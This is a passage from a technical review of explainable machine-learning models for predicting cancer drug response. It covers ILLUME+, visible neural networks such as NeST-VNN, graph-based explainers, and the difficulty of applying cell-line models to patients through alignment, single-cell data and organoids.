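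The simpler model, or surrogate, doesn't always agree with the boosted trees it approximates. The logistic regression's agreement score ranged from 0.88 to 1 depending on the drug. For rules, the researchers used a decision tree as the surrogate instead, and its agreement fell as low as 0.74 for the drug BMS-536924. The rules for this drug are therefore an imperfect description of the boosted trees, which were often wrong themselves, with an F1 score of only 0.40.

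Ciaperoni and colleagues also tried the pipeline on eight drugs with TabPFN, a pretrained deep network for tabular data, in place of the boosted trees. The predictions were about as accurate, but the surrogate matched TabPFN less closely than it had matched the trees, and the gene scores were less stable and agreed less with known pathways. ILLUME+ may therefore perform worse with deep models than with boosted trees.

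### Gene scores compared with SHAP and LIME

The researchers compared ILLUME+ with SHAP and with LIME, which perturbs a sample's inputs and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. They scored each method's ranking of a drug's targets by giving a target at rank j a credit of 1/log₂(j + 1), which is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. ILLUME+ ranked the targets higher than both other methods did. It also ranked genes from the targets' pathways higher than SHAP did, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and about as high as LIME did.

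These comparisons cover only 20 of the 151 drugs with suitable data, because Ciaperoni and colleagues kept only drugs whose targets all passed the gene selection. This is fair to SHAP and LIME, which started from the same genes, but it can't show how often ILLUME+ would find the target of an arbitrary drug. For the other 131 drugs, Boruta had already discarded at least one target. It kept about 1,500 genes per drug on average, and a random selection of that size would include any given gene 8% of the time. Boruta kept every target for 13% of the drugs, which is not far above 8%, although keeping every target is harder for the many drugs that have several. The result fits the finding by Parca and colleagues that a target's expression often carries little information about the response.

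ILLUME+ also gave more similar explanations than SHAP for similar cell lines. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare each line's scores with those of its nearest neighbours in the same predicted class, and recorded the worst match. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions. On five drugs outside the main analysis, the median worst match was 0.63 with ILLUME+ and 0.50 with SHAP for sensitive lines, and 0.47 and 0.38 for resistant lines.

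Part of this advantage arises because the ILLUME+ score is a weight, while a SHAP value also depends on how far a gene's expression is from the baseline. For example, a linear model might give equal weight to two genes, with only gene 1 raised in one tumour and only gene 2 raised in another. The weights are the same for both tumours, so their similarity is 1, but the SHAP values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. Both methods describe the model correctly. A fairer test would multiply the ILLUME+ weights by each gene's distance from the baseline before comparing them.

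For 14 drugs from the PRISM screen, ILLUME+ found at least one enriched pathway in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for SHAP. However, an enriched pathway is not necessarily a correct explanation. For SGC0946, which blocks an enzyme that chemically marks the proteins around DNA, ILLUME+ highlighted odour receptor genes in sensitive cell lines. The researchers consider this consistent with how the drug works, but the boosted trees for SGC0946 had an F1 score of 0.347, barely better than guessing, so there was little predictive success for these genes to explain.

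### Pairs of genes

Two genes interact in a model if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the model x₁ + x₂ there is no interaction, because raising x₁ by 1 always adds 1. In x₁·x₂ there is, because the effect of raising x₁ depends on x₂. One can measure an interaction by comparing four predictions:

f(both genes changed) − f(only gene 1 changed) − f(only gene 2 changed) + f(neither changed)

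If both genes rise from 0 to 1, this quantity is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product. One version of SHAP averages it over the possible states of the other genes.

ILLUME+ instead starts with rules from the decision tree. One rule predicts resistance to AZD3759, which blocks EGFR, if EGFR expression is low and 15 other conditions are met. The EGFR condition makes biological sense. But two of the others together require the odour receptor gene OR6K3 to have a standardised value between −0.068 and −0.009, which probably just means that the gene is silent, as it would be in most tumours.

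Ciaperoni and colleagues then counted how often two genes appear in the same rule and calculated the lift:

lift = P(both genes) / (P(gene A) × P(gene B))

Suppose there are 200 rules, with gene A in 20 of them, gene B in 10 and both in 5. If the genes appeared independently, they would appear together in one rule on average, so the lift is 5. A high lift can also come from very little data. If two genes each appear only once, in the same rule, their lift is 200.

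Lift measures whether the rules use two genes together, but genes can be used together without interacting. A tree that approximates x₁ + x₂ needs conditions on both genes, even though their effects just add up. The design of ILLUME+ also makes some pairs more likely. The version that produces rules builds each of its 96 numbers from at most two genes, so genes that share a number tend to enter the rules together.

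The researchers therefore ran a separate check by fitting a logistic regression with a product term to each pair. For some drugs, the product term was significant for up to about 70–75% of the 1,000 pairs with the highest lift, a larger share than among the 1,000 pairs with the lowest lift. This is better evidence of interaction than lift alone, although it comes from the same prediction task.

They also tested whether the pairs made biological sense. For each gene in a pair, they listed all the genes that share at least one pathway with it in Reactome, a database of human pathways, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. For all 20 drugs, the overlap was significantly greater for the top 1,000 pairs than for the bottom 1,000. With SHAP's interaction values, this was true for only 40% of the drugs.

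This is the strongest result for ILLUME+'s pairs, but the significance tests probably exaggerate it. As few as 46 genes can form 1,000 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. The pathways are also very broad. "Infectious disease", for example, counts as related to the mechanism of three of the 20 drugs, because it contains their targets.

A network of all the pairs gave weaker results. The researchers tested whether genes from the same pathway were more closely connected to each other than random genes with similar connection strengths. The p-value was below 0.05 for 8% of pathways among sensitive lines and 6.5% among resistant lines, compared with the 5% expected by chance. At the looser threshold of 0.1, 9.5% of pathways passed among sensitive lines, slightly less than the 10% expected by chance.

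The researchers also tested whether connections within a pathway differed between sensitive and resistant lines. About 6% of pathways had p-values below 0.05, but about 10% would be expected by chance because the researchers calculated a p-value for each direction and kept the smaller one. These tests provide almost no evidence that the network reproduces known pathways, although the overlap test suggests that its strongest pairs often belong to related pathways.

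### Networks with pathways built in

In an ordinary neural network, every unit in one layer can feed every unit in the next, and the units have no biological meaning. A visible neural network removes most of these connections. It has a small group of units for each known cell component or process, and each group receives signals only from the genes and smaller components that belong to it. For example, the group for the cell cycle might receive input from the group for the protein complex that contains CDK4, which in turn receives input from the CDK4 gene.

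DrugCell, published by Kuenzi and colleagues in 2020, applied this design to drug response. As *A review of deep learning applications in human genomics* describes, one branch covers 2,086 processes from the Gene Ontology, a database of cell components, functions and processes, while an ordinary network handles the drug's Morgan fingerprint. DrugCell takes mutations as input instead of gene expression. Its two branches join only in the final layers, so the model gives a process the same state in a given tumour whatever the drug.

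In *A deep learning model of tumor cell architecture elucidates response and resistance*, Park, Silva and colleagues (2024) avoided this limitation by training a separate network for each drug. They concentrated on palbociclib, a breast cancer drug that blocks CDK4 and CDK6, two proteins that allow cells to start dividing. Instead of the Gene Ontology, they used NeST, a map of 395 groups of proteins (assemblies) in which cancer mutations accumulate more than expected. The same laboratory had derived NeST from protein interaction experiments and other large datasets.

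The network, NeST-VNN, uses 718 genes that clinical cancer tests cover. For each gene, it receives three yes-or-no inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, present in extra copies or deleted. These feed into 131 assemblies arranged in seven layers, and the last assembly predicts the area under the dose-response curve. Training minimises

error of the final prediction + 0.3 × sum of the errors of the other assemblies' predictions + a penalty on large weights

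The middle term trains every assembly to predict the drug response on its own. This helps to train the lower layers, but it also affects the later explanation, because each assembly's state will tend to track the response even if the final prediction does not need that assembly.

Park and colleagues trained the palbociclib network on 947 cell lines and tested it on lines not used in training. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was about 0.33. This is modest, but it doesn't reflect differences in average effect between drugs, because the network covers only one drug. NeST-VNN significantly outperformed a linear model and an ordinary neural network with the same number of units and layers. It was slightly better than a random forest, but not significantly. It was the best of the four models for 63% of 51 drugs (palbociclib and 50 others).

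The predictions become more reliable if the network only classifies clear cases. When Park and colleagues divided the lines at the median, the odds of actual resistance were 6 times higher for lines predicted to be resistant than for lines predicted to be sensitive. When they required a prediction at least one standard deviation from the median, the ratio rose to 40, but 66% of the lines went unclassified.

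### Testing the assemblies in living cells

Park and colleagues measured an assembly's importance by using a linear model to predict the network's final output from that assembly's units alone. The importance is the correlation between the linear model's prediction and the network's. It reflects how much information about the output the units carry, rather than how much the output would change if the assembly were removed. Larger assemblies near the output tended to score higher, as expected of units that combine more information.

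To check that a high score reflected the proteins in an assembly as well as its size and position, the researchers trained 500 control networks with randomly reassigned genes, keeping each assembly's size and place in the hierarchy. Eight largely separate assemblies had high importance and scored significantly above these controls. Together they covered 90 genes involved in cell division, DNA repair, growth signals and the control of gene activity. Assemblies containing CDK4 or CDK6 also scored higher than expected by chance, so the network had linked the drug to its targets without any description of the drug.

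Park and colleagues then used CRISPR, a technique that can switch chosen genes off or on in living cells. They first used a published experiment in which another team knocked out genes across the genome in breast cancer cells treated with palbociclib. Knockouts that changed the cells' growth were more concentrated in the eight assemblies than in eight that were unimportant to the network's predictions (p = 0.005). The difference disappeared in cells without palbociclib, which suggests that the genes influence the response to the drug and are not simply essential to every cell.

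In a new experiment, the team knocked out genes from the assemblies together with CDK4 or CDK6, to imitate the drug. Only six of the eight assemblies had enough genes in this experiment, and knockouts in all six tended to help the cells grow. By the team's count, seven of the eight assemblies had support from at least one screen.

A third experiment tested a prediction about resistance. The network had associated resistance with extra copies of five genes that encode members of a 15-protein assembly, which helps to control which genes are active. Extra copies usually raise a gene's activity, so instead of knocking the five genes out, the researchers used CRISPR to increase their expression in lung cancer cells. This worked for four of the genes, but not for MYC, which was already very active in these cells.

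Under palbociclib, raising KAT6A or TBL1XR1 levels led to about 2.5 times as many cells copying their DNA as in the controls, and raising RUNX1 levels led to about 1.5 times as many. Raising KAT6A or TBL1XR1 levels also more than doubled the chemical marking of RB, the protein through which CDK4 and CDK6 control cell division. This is much stronger evidence than a match with published papers, because the researchers changed the genes in the predicted direction and saw an effect on the process that the drug blocks. However, the evidence comes from one cell line, and the experiment measured DNA copying after a day of treatment, not long-term survival.

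*Cancer Mutations Converge on a Collection of Protein Assemblies to Predict Resistance* extends the approach to drugs that cause replication stress, a disruption of DNA copying. The models identified 41 assemblies with alterations in hundreds of genes. Knockout screens showed that 30 of these assemblies affect sensitivity to the drugs or the cell's ability to resume copying. The strength of this result depends on how many other assemblies would pass the same test. A random choice of cancer-related assemblies might also do fairly well, because many genes for DNA repair and cell division affect sensitivity to such drugs.

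### Scoring the connections between processes

The importance score used by Park and colleagues summarises many samples. Feng, Gnanaolivu and colleagues (2024), in *Variational and Explanatory Neural Networks for Encoding Cancer Profiles*, wanted to trace individual predictions through a visible network, so they developed graph integrated gradients. It applies integrated gradients to each connection instead of to the whole model. If process i feeds process j, and each has a state consisting of a single number v, the score is

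score(i → j) = (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂fⱼ/∂vᵢ dα

Here v′ᵢ is the baseline state of i, fⱼ calculates the state of j from its inputs, and α moves all those inputs from their baseline states to their actual states. If fⱼ = 2v₁ + v₂, and the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the two connections score 2 and 3. In the full formula, each process has several numbers, and a weighted sum combines their scores.

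Such a score explains the state of process j, which may have little influence on the final prediction. To find the main routes, Feng and colleagues start at the output and work backward, keeping the highest-scoring connections at each step. This makes a readable diagram, but it can miss a process that influences the prediction through many weak connections.

The VETE network uses expression data and 2,086 Gene Ontology terms, the same number as DrugCell. It has over 180 million adjustable weights, although the data contain only 1,007 cell lines. On new cell lines, its predictions had an overall correlation of 0.725 with the measurements, the highest of four models. Much of this correlation probably reflects the drugs' average effects, as with other models that pool many drugs.

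Feng and colleagues used the method to explain predictions for docetaxel in breast and ovarian cancer. The diagrams for both cancers included protein phosphorylation, a growth-signalling pathway and heart development. The researchers linked heart development to docetaxel's known potential to damage the heart. But VETE was trained on the survival of cancer cells in plates, which contains no information about the heart. Genes involved in heart development also have other roles in the body, and one of these more likely explains the result. Interpreting a process by its name can therefore lead researchers to an explanation that the model could not have learned from its data.

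Feng and colleagues acknowledge that well-studied processes can dominate the diagrams. They suggest comparing a drug's effect in two cancers directly by using one cancer as the baseline for the other, though their own diagrams use a baseline of zero for simplicity.

### Explanations made of cell lines and drugs

Some networks in this field connect cell lines and drugs instead of genes. *DRExplainer* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph of 477 cell lines and 157 drugs. Its connections record which lines are sensitive or resistant to which drugs, as well as similarities between lines and between drugs. A graph neural network predicts missing responses, and a learned mask, similar to GNNExplainer's, selects the existing connections that matter most for a prediction.

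DRExplainer explains its prediction that the ovarian cancer cell line SKOV3 is sensitive to 5-fluorouracil by listing four other cell lines that are sensitive to the drug and one that resembles SKOV3. The list could help a reader judge whether the prediction rests on relevant examples, but it includes no genes or pathways, so it can't explain how the drug works.

How the researchers defined responses makes explanations of this kind more likely. They used the same cutoffs for every drug, calling a response sensitive if the ln IC50 was below −3 and resistant if it was above 3, and left out everything in between. Because drugs differ widely in average potency, a potent drug will have mostly sensitive connections and a weak one mostly resistant connections. The network can then often predict a cell line's response from how other lines responded to the same drug.

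To score the explanations, Shi and colleagues constructed a set of correct answers. A connection counts as correct if it belongs to one of three patterns:

- a similar cell line has the same response to the same drug;
- the same cell line has the same response to a similar drug;
- a similar cell line has the same response to a similar drug.

By this standard, 42% of the connections that DRExplainer selected were correct, compared with 40% for an older method called ExplaiNE. DRExplainer also found more of the correct connections, 37% against 29%. Its reported F1 score of 0.421 must be a mistake, because F1 can't be higher than the average of DRExplainer's two shares, which is 0.397.

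The larger problem is that the correct answers used to score explanations rest on an assumption about how predictions ought to work. Nobody knows whether the model makes its predictions this way, and no experiment has shown that these connections explain the drug response. If the model relied on something else, a faithful explanation would get a low score.

*Controllable Edge-Type-Specific Interpretation in Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, is an example of how this can distort a method. The researchers noticed that explanations rarely included sensitive responses, so their method, CETExplainer, gives two of the four types of connection four times as much weight as the others. The share of sensitive connections rose from 2% to 11%, and the F1 score reached 0.66. But the researchers chose these weights by hand, so the change reflects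 what they wanted the explanations to contain, not anything new about the network. For about two thirds of the predictions, more than 1,000 connections counted as correct, which also makes it easier to select correct ones.

### The dispute over prior knowledge

Supporters of visible networks argue that prior knowledge makes up for the shortage of cell lines. A model can learn almost nothing from a single mutation that occurs in only three lines. If 20 such mutations affect the same protein assembly, a network that groups them can learn from all those lines together. Park and colleagues see this as the main strength of their design. Units in the network also correspond to known parts of the cell that a laboratory can disturb, as their CRISPR experiments did, whereas an unnamed unit in an ordinary network gives biologists nothing to test.

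Critics object that the chosen pathways limit what a model can discover. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that built-in knowledge makes it hard to separate what the model learned from what its designers assumed. A visible network can explain a prediction only through the processes on its map, even if the real cause is a process missing from it. Park and colleagues accept that NeST is incomplete and probably includes some irrelevant assemblies, but note that researchers can update the map as new data arrive.

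The two sides can test part of this disagreement by replacing the real pathways with random ones. If the real pathways help the model predict drug response, accuracy should fall. Li, Hostallero and Emad reported in 2023 that random pathways often worked about as well as real ones in interpretable drug response models.

This could happen for at least two reasons. A random group of genes may contain nearly as much information about the response as a real pathway, as Parca and colleagues found for gene sets around drug targets. Removing connections also makes a network less able to memorise its training data, whichever connections remain. If 718 genes feed 131 units, a fully connected layer has about 94,000 weights, but a layer in which each unit receives only 30 genes has fewer than 4,000. NeST-VNN's advantage over an ordinary network of the same size could therefore come from having fewer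 connections rather than from having the right ones.

When a network built on random pathways predicts as accurately as one built on real pathways, good predictions are no evidence that the units represent the pathways they are named after. The explanations therefore need their own tests. They could still be right, because the network with real pathways might give most weight to the processes that matter.

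Park and colleagues partly answered this question by training 500 control networks, which showed that the eight selected assemblies carry more information about the prediction than random groups of the same size in the same positions. However, they used these networks to judge importance, not to test whether real assemblies make the predictions more accurate.

Park and colleagues also compared their network with a simpler approach, which is to train an ordinary model and look for enrichment afterwards. They ranked genes by importance in a random forest, calculated an enrichment score for each assembly, and checked both sets of scores against the palbociclib knockout experiment. The correlation with the experimental results was 0.33 for the visible network's scores and 0.07 for the random forest's, even though the two models predicted about equally well.

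This is the best evidence that building in the assemblies can improve an explanation without improving the prediction. But importance in the visible network rises with an assembly's size, and the enrichment of knockouts may too, so some of the 0.33 correlation could reflect size rather than biology. The control networks have assemblies of the same sizes but with random genes, so calculating the same correlation for them would show how much of it remains without the biology.

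## Applying cell-line models to patients

The strongest evidence for an explanation so far, the CRISPR experiments by Park and colleagues, comes from cancer cells in a dish. A model trained on cell lines processes a patient's biopsy as if it were another cell line, which rarely works well. The models that Bernett and colleagues tested lost accuracy even on patients' cells outside the body. *GCNPath*, which presents a newer model, cites a study in which Shen and colleagues tested nine models on patients who had received a single drug. Shen and colleagues concluded that current cell-line models do not accurately predict how patients respond.

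### What a cell line leaves out

A tumour biopsy contains both cancer cells and cells from the tumour's microenvironment, such as fibroblasts (which build connective tissue), blood vessel cells and immune cells. All of them contribute RNA to the sample. A cell-line model applies the weights it learned from cancer cells to all of this RNA, so its prediction shifts with the mix of cells. An explanation can then rank a gene highly because the sample contained many immune cells, even if the gene is not expressed in the cancer cells. Cell-line screens also lack these other cells, so they miss any drug effect that depends on them, such as when an antibody marks cancer cells for the immune system to attack.

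Cancer cells within a tumour also differ from one another. Bulk sequencing measures the average over the whole sample, so a resistant population that makes up a twentieth of the tumour hardly changes the profile, yet it can regrow after treatment. *DAGFormer* cites growing evidence that such populations exist before treatment starts and lead to relapse. Averages can also make explanations misleading when genes act together. If half the cells express only gene 1, at level 2, and the other half express only gene 2, at level 2, both averages are 1. A model that multiplies the averages gets 1, and the explanation divides the credit between the genes, although the product is zero in every cell.

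Cell-line screens typically expose cells to a drug for three days. In a patient, the body absorbs the drug, carries it to the tumour and breaks it down at rates that vary from person to person. Two patients with identical tumours can therefore respond differently for reasons unrelated to the tumour's genes. Attribution will still divide the prediction among those genes, because they are the model's only input about the patient. Cyclophosphamide is an extreme case because the liver has to convert it into its active form, so a screen that adds the unconverted drug to cancer cells measures very little of its effect in a patient.

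Earlier treatment kills sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones, so a model that uses the biopsy from diagnosis may predict the response of the original tumour rather than the current one. In a more recent biopsy, some genes will be active because the cells are still reacting to the last drug. A high importance score for such a gene may reflect the patient's earlier treatment rather than a cause of resistance.

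Most screens test one drug at a time, while many patients receive several. If a tumour shrinks on drugs A and B, a researcher will count a model's prediction of sensitivity to A as correct, even if B alone caused the response. In that case, the gene scores for A will seem to explain a response that A did not cause. *Predicting heterogeneity in clone-specific therapeutic vulnerabilities using single-cell transcriptomic signatures* identifies the patient's overall health as another factor that makes responses in the body hard to predict.

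### A gene that measures the biopsy

The gene TAGLN is a marker of myofibroblasts, a kind of fibroblast common in tumours. Cancer cells can also express it when they take on features of connective tissue. In a cell line, any TAGLN RNA must come from the cancer cells, but in a biopsy much of it may come from non-cancerous cells nearby.

Suppose that, among cell lines, each extra unit of TAGLN expression raises a drug's ln IC50 by 0.3, and a model learns this as a weight. The baseline is a cell line with an expression of 1. In one patient's tumour, the cancer cells express the gene at 1 and the fibroblasts at 11. A doctor takes two biopsies from different parts of the tumour, and the laboratory measures the average expression across all the cells in each.

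| | Biopsy A | Biopsy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fibroblasts | 10% | 50% |
| Measured expression | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 |
| Score of TAGLN | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Predicted IC50 relative to the baseline | 1.3 times | 4.5 times |

The cancer cells are the same in both biopsies, but the model predicts an IC50 more than three times as high for biopsy B. The explanation's scores accurately reflect how the model made its prediction. TAGLN could also rank highly every time the model is retrained, and switching the gene off in cell lines could make them more sensitive to the drug. An explanation can therefore pass every laboratory check on cell lines and still be wrong about the patient, because the TAGLN value given to the model mostly measured fibroblasts.

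Subtracting the average difference between tumours and cell lines would not solve this. If a typical tumour has 30% fibroblasts, its TAGLN expression is 4, so the subtraction puts the two biopsies at −2 and +2, as far apart as before.

Researchers can instead estimate the share of each cell type and subtract the contribution of the non-cancer cells. *scPER* describes one such method, which uses single-cell profiles as a reference. For biopsy B, the correct fibroblast share of 50% gives (6 − 0.5 × 11)/0.5 = 1, the true value in the cancer cells. But an estimate of 45% gives 1.9, and 55% gives −0.1, which is impossible. The correction is least reliable for genes that other cells express much more strongly than the cancer cells do, which are also the genes that most need correcting.

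The mix of cells in a tumour can help predict its response to treatment. In *A predictive endocrine resistance index accurately stratifies luminal breast cancer treatment responders*, breast tumours that did not respond to hormone-blocking drugs had more immune cells, and fewer fibroblasts and blood vessel cells, than those that did. One version of the index uses blood vessel content as an input. A model trained on such patients can learn how fibroblasts relate to outcome, but the cell-line model in the example can't. It treats fibroblast RNA as a sign of resistance, which is the wrong direction for these patients.

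### Aligning tumours with cell lines

Deep learning researchers have most often addressed this problem by training models to represent tumours and cell lines similarly. CODE-AE, which He and colleagues published in 2022, splits each expression profile into a part that both kinds of sample share and a part specific to one kind. A second network uses the shared part to classify each sample as a cell line or a tumour, and training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer distinguish them. The response predictor uses only the shared part, so it can learn from cell lines and then make predictions for tumours.

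Kuang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TMEDRP*, compared ten methods of this general kind on 1,186 patient records covering nine drugs. Patients whose tumours shrank substantially or disappeared counted as sensitive, and those with stable or growing tumours as resistant. The average area under the ROC curve across the drugs was 0.494 for CODE-AE, which is no better than guessing. The best earlier method, TransDRP, reached 0.546, and the researchers' own method, TMEDRP, reached 0.616.

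The other measures make TMEDRP look better than it is. For a method that guesses, the area under the precision-recall curve roughly equals the share of responders. CODE-AE scored 0.672 on this measure, so about two thirds of the patients probably responded. Calling every patient sensitive would then give an accuracy of about 67% and an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 69.8% and 0.76 for TMEDRP.

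Alignment can also create errors. Kuang and colleagues labelled a cell line as sensitive if its response was better than the average for that drug, so about half the lines should be labelled sensitive. If a network makes the cell-line and patient samples match perfectly, it will also predict sensitivity in about half of the patients, even when two thirds of them respond.

Alignment also treats the microenvironment as noise, a weakness TMEDRP is meant to avoid. It processes 574 genes from microenvironment pathways separately and adds their contribution to the prediction. However, all the response labels in its training come from cell lines, which have no microenvironment. Training also uses tumours without response labels, but to make the model more confident when two slightly different versions of the model agree and less confident when they disagree. Neither source contains information about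 how fibroblasts or immune cells change a patient's response. Kuang and colleagues suggest that blood vessel growth protects resistant tumours from cyclophosphamide. They may be right, but the model did not learn this from patients who took the drug.

Testing whether a cell-line model works for patients requires data from real patients. Baker, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Invertible World Models*, trained a random forest on 83 colorectal cell lines and used a language model to interpret its predictions. They report that the system separated 200 simulated patients into groups with very different survival (p < 0.0001). They had assigned the survival times with a formula based on two genetic features, both of which are also inputs to the random forest, so the result shows that the predictions follow the formula. On the real cell lines, the correlation between predicted and measured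 response was 0.268.

### A prediction for each population of cells

Single-cell sequencing measures the RNA of each cell separately, so researchers can exclude the non-cancer cells and make a separate prediction for each population of cancer cells. Sinha, Vegesna and colleagues (2024) built a model for each drug in *PERCEPTION predicts patient response and resistance to treatment using single-cell transcriptomics*.

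1. They fitted a linear model to the bulk expression and PRISM drug responses of 318 cell lines.
2. They used single-cell data on 169 other lines to choose how many genes the model should use. On average it uses 76.
3. For a patient, they grouped the tumour's cancer cells into populations with similar expression (clones) and predicted each clone's response from its average profile.

PERCEPTION is therefore not a deep network, and its weights can be read directly. Skipping the first step and training only on single-cell data lowered the correlation on unseen cell lines from 0.39 to 0.22. Even with both steps, only 44 of 133 approved cancer drugs passed the researchers' correlation threshold of 0.3.

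PERCEPTION predicts a patient's response from the responses of the tumour's clones. It assumes that each clone responds to a drug combination as it would to the most effective drug in it, and that the most resistant clone determines the patient's outcome. The numbers for the invented tumour below are the predicted share of cells killed.

| | Share of tumour | Drug A | Drug B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
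| Clone 1 | 70% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Clone 2 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.36 | |

Drug A has the better average but would leave most of clone 2 alive. The predicted response to the combination is 0.5, the value for the clone that responds less well.

Sinha and colleagues chose this rule using 28 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had received four drugs together. They tried five rules, and the areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. The best was a version that also weights the most resistant clone by its share of the tumour. Because they chose it using the same patients, 0.83 is probably an overestimate. Two of the four drugs work at least partly through the immune system, an effect that a screen of cancer cells can't measure.

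The breast cancer test is fairer because the researchers had fixed the rule beforehand. In the FELINE trial, patients received the hormone-blocking drug letrozole, either alone or with ribociclib, which blocks CDK4 and CDK6. The ribociclib model had a correlation of 0.26, below the usual threshold, but Sinha and colleagues used it anyway. Among the 14 patients who took both drugs, seven of whom responded, the area under the ROC curve was 0.776, meaning the model ranked the responder higher in 38 of the 49 pairs of responders and non-responders. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.

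They also studied biopsies from 24 lung cancer patients, most of them taken during treatment. Among patients whose disease was progressing, predicted resistance was higher in those who had been on treatment longer (rank correlation 0.63), but this was not the case among patients who were responding well. This supports the idea that the model detects acquired resistance, though by the time the disease is progressing, a scan might show the same thing.

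The myeloma model's genes are harder to explain. They came mostly from the metabolism of surfactant, which keeps the lungs' air sacs open, and from the processing of mucins, the proteins in mucus. Neither has an obvious connection to a cancer of the bone marrow. The model was trained on lines from 21 cancer types, so these genes may distinguish lung and gut cancers from the rest. Using single-cell data keeps the fibroblasts out of the input but doesn't remove the tissue markers the model has already learned.

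NIH, where much of the team worked, expects accuracy to improve as single-cell data become more common. Newer methods use deep networks. *A disentangled transformer-based transfer learning framework to predict patient drug response* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines single-cell profiles with the kind of separation that CODE-AE introduced. DAGFormer outperformed its competitors for seven drugs in predicting how resistant cells present before treatment would respond, but the cells came from two cell lines.

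### Learning from organoids

A tumour organoid is a small three-dimensional culture grown from a patient's tumour. It keeps more of the tumour's structure and variety than a cell line does, though it usually lacks blood vessels and immune cells.

Doctors could test drugs on organoids grown from the patient's own tumour instead of using a model. *Application and challenges of tumor organoid technology in precision immunotherapy* reviews how well this works. In a study of metastatic gastrointestinal cancers by Vlachogiannis and colleagues, 88% of the positive organoid tests matched a response in the patient, and every negative test matched a treatment failure. Yao and colleagues tested organoids from 80 people with rectal cancer and reported 84.43% accuracy. Since 84.43% of 80 is not a whole number, they must have counted something other than patients, probably several treatments for each patient.

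These results are far better than those of any cell-line model, but growing organoids takes time and doesn't always succeed. A laboratory protocol from the University of California, Los Angeles, takes up to two weeks and gives drug responses about a week after the organoids are established, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Powered Platform Enables Single-Organoid Drug Response Profiling* (2026). So far the team has demonstrated it on two breast cancer cell lines and one patient's tumour.

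A model can extend such tests to patients without organoids. Researchers usually train it on the large cell-line screens, then fine-tune it (continue training) on the much smaller organoid data. *Pre-Training on In Vitro and Fine-Tuning on Patient-Derived Data* argued in 2022 that this improves deep networks. PharmaFormer, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, takes this approach with a transformer that combines gene expression with the drug's structure. drevalpy, the software behind DrEval, now includes PharmaFormer, so other researchers can compare it with a random forest under the same conditions.

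Kong, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a simpler method in *Network-based machine learning in colorectal and bladder organoid models*. They used a map of gene interactions to select expression markers from organoid data, then tested the markers on 114 people with colorectal cancer who had taken 5-fluorouracil and 77 with bladder cancer who had taken cisplatin. They report accurate predictions for both drugs. The evidence is limited to one drug in each of two cancers, but it does come from testing organoid-derived markers on patients.

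*ODFormer* describes a deep network for pancreatic cancer trained on drug tests of 183 organoids. It reports that the network's predictions agreed with later changes in CA19-9, a substance in the blood that tends to rise and fall with the amount of pancreatic cancer. Changes in CA19-9 are a useful early sign of response, but they can't replace survival as an outcome.

In all these models, attribution explains only how organoids respond to drugs, so genes that protect a tumour by recruiting immune cells or blood vessels would still score close to zero.

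### Matching drugs through gene interactions

SELECT predicts drug response from synthetic lethality, without training on drug-response data. Two genes are synthetic lethal partners if a cell survives the loss of either one but dies if it loses both. A drug that blocks one gene's protein should therefore work best in tumours where the partner gene is already inactive. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic lethality-mediated precision oncology via the tumor transcriptome*, identified likely partners of each drug's targets from large collections of cell-line and tumour data. A tumour's score for a targeted drug is the fraction of those partners that are inactive, as judged by low expression.

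The researchers tested SELECT on data from 35 published trials in ten cancer types and found it predictive in 80% of the trials. In 2023, Dinstag, Shulman and colleagues introduced a successor, ENLIGHT, in *Clinically oriented prediction of patient response to targeted and immunotherapies from the tumor transcriptome*. In 21 trial datasets they had kept aside for evaluation, the odds of response were about 2.6 times as high for patients whose treatment ENLIGHT recommended as for the others. If 30% of the others responded, about 53% of the patients whose treatment it recommended would respond.

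The list of inactive partner genes that SELECT uses to make a prediction also explains it. This list is much easier to check than 19,000 attribution scores, and a laboratory can test each pair by switching off both genes. But if fibroblasts in the biopsy express a partner gene that the cancer cells have lost, the bulk profile still shows it as active, and SELECT misses a reason to use the drug.

### Training on patients

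A model trained directly on treated patients does not need cell lines as a substitute. NEO, the model in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*, was trained this way to predict whether drug treatment before surgery would leave no invasive cancer. The developers had 1,080 patients to train on, which is few for a network that analyses microscope images, so they split the task in two. One network was trained on 8,742 patients with many types of cancer to infer gene expression from images of stained tissue. The developers then condensed the inferred expression to five numbers and trained small models to predict the outcome from these and eight clinical variables.

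On 1,412 patients from nine other cohorts, the model's pooled area under the ROC curve was 0.79, ranging from 0.66 to 0.88 between cohorts. Some of this performance comes from recognising the main breast cancer subtypes, which doctors already test for. Within subtypes, the area was between 0.67 and 0.76. In a direct comparison using one version of the model, the area was 0.746 with clinical variables alone and 0.785 when inferred expression was added. Without the clinical variables, the area was 0.697. That is still higher than TMEDRP's 0.616, although the drugs and outcomes differ too much for a close comparison.

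NEO also gave nearly the same score to different samples of one tumour. Differences between slides from the same patient accounted for only 5% of the variation in scores. This consistency matters because a needle biopsy typically collects less than 1% of the tumour. In an earlier study of five gene expression tests, a quarter of patients changed risk category depending on which region the laboratory measured. NEO's consistency comes partly from its clinical variables, which are the same for every slide from a patient. A version that used only images needed an average of 1.4 slides to meet the developers' standard for stability.

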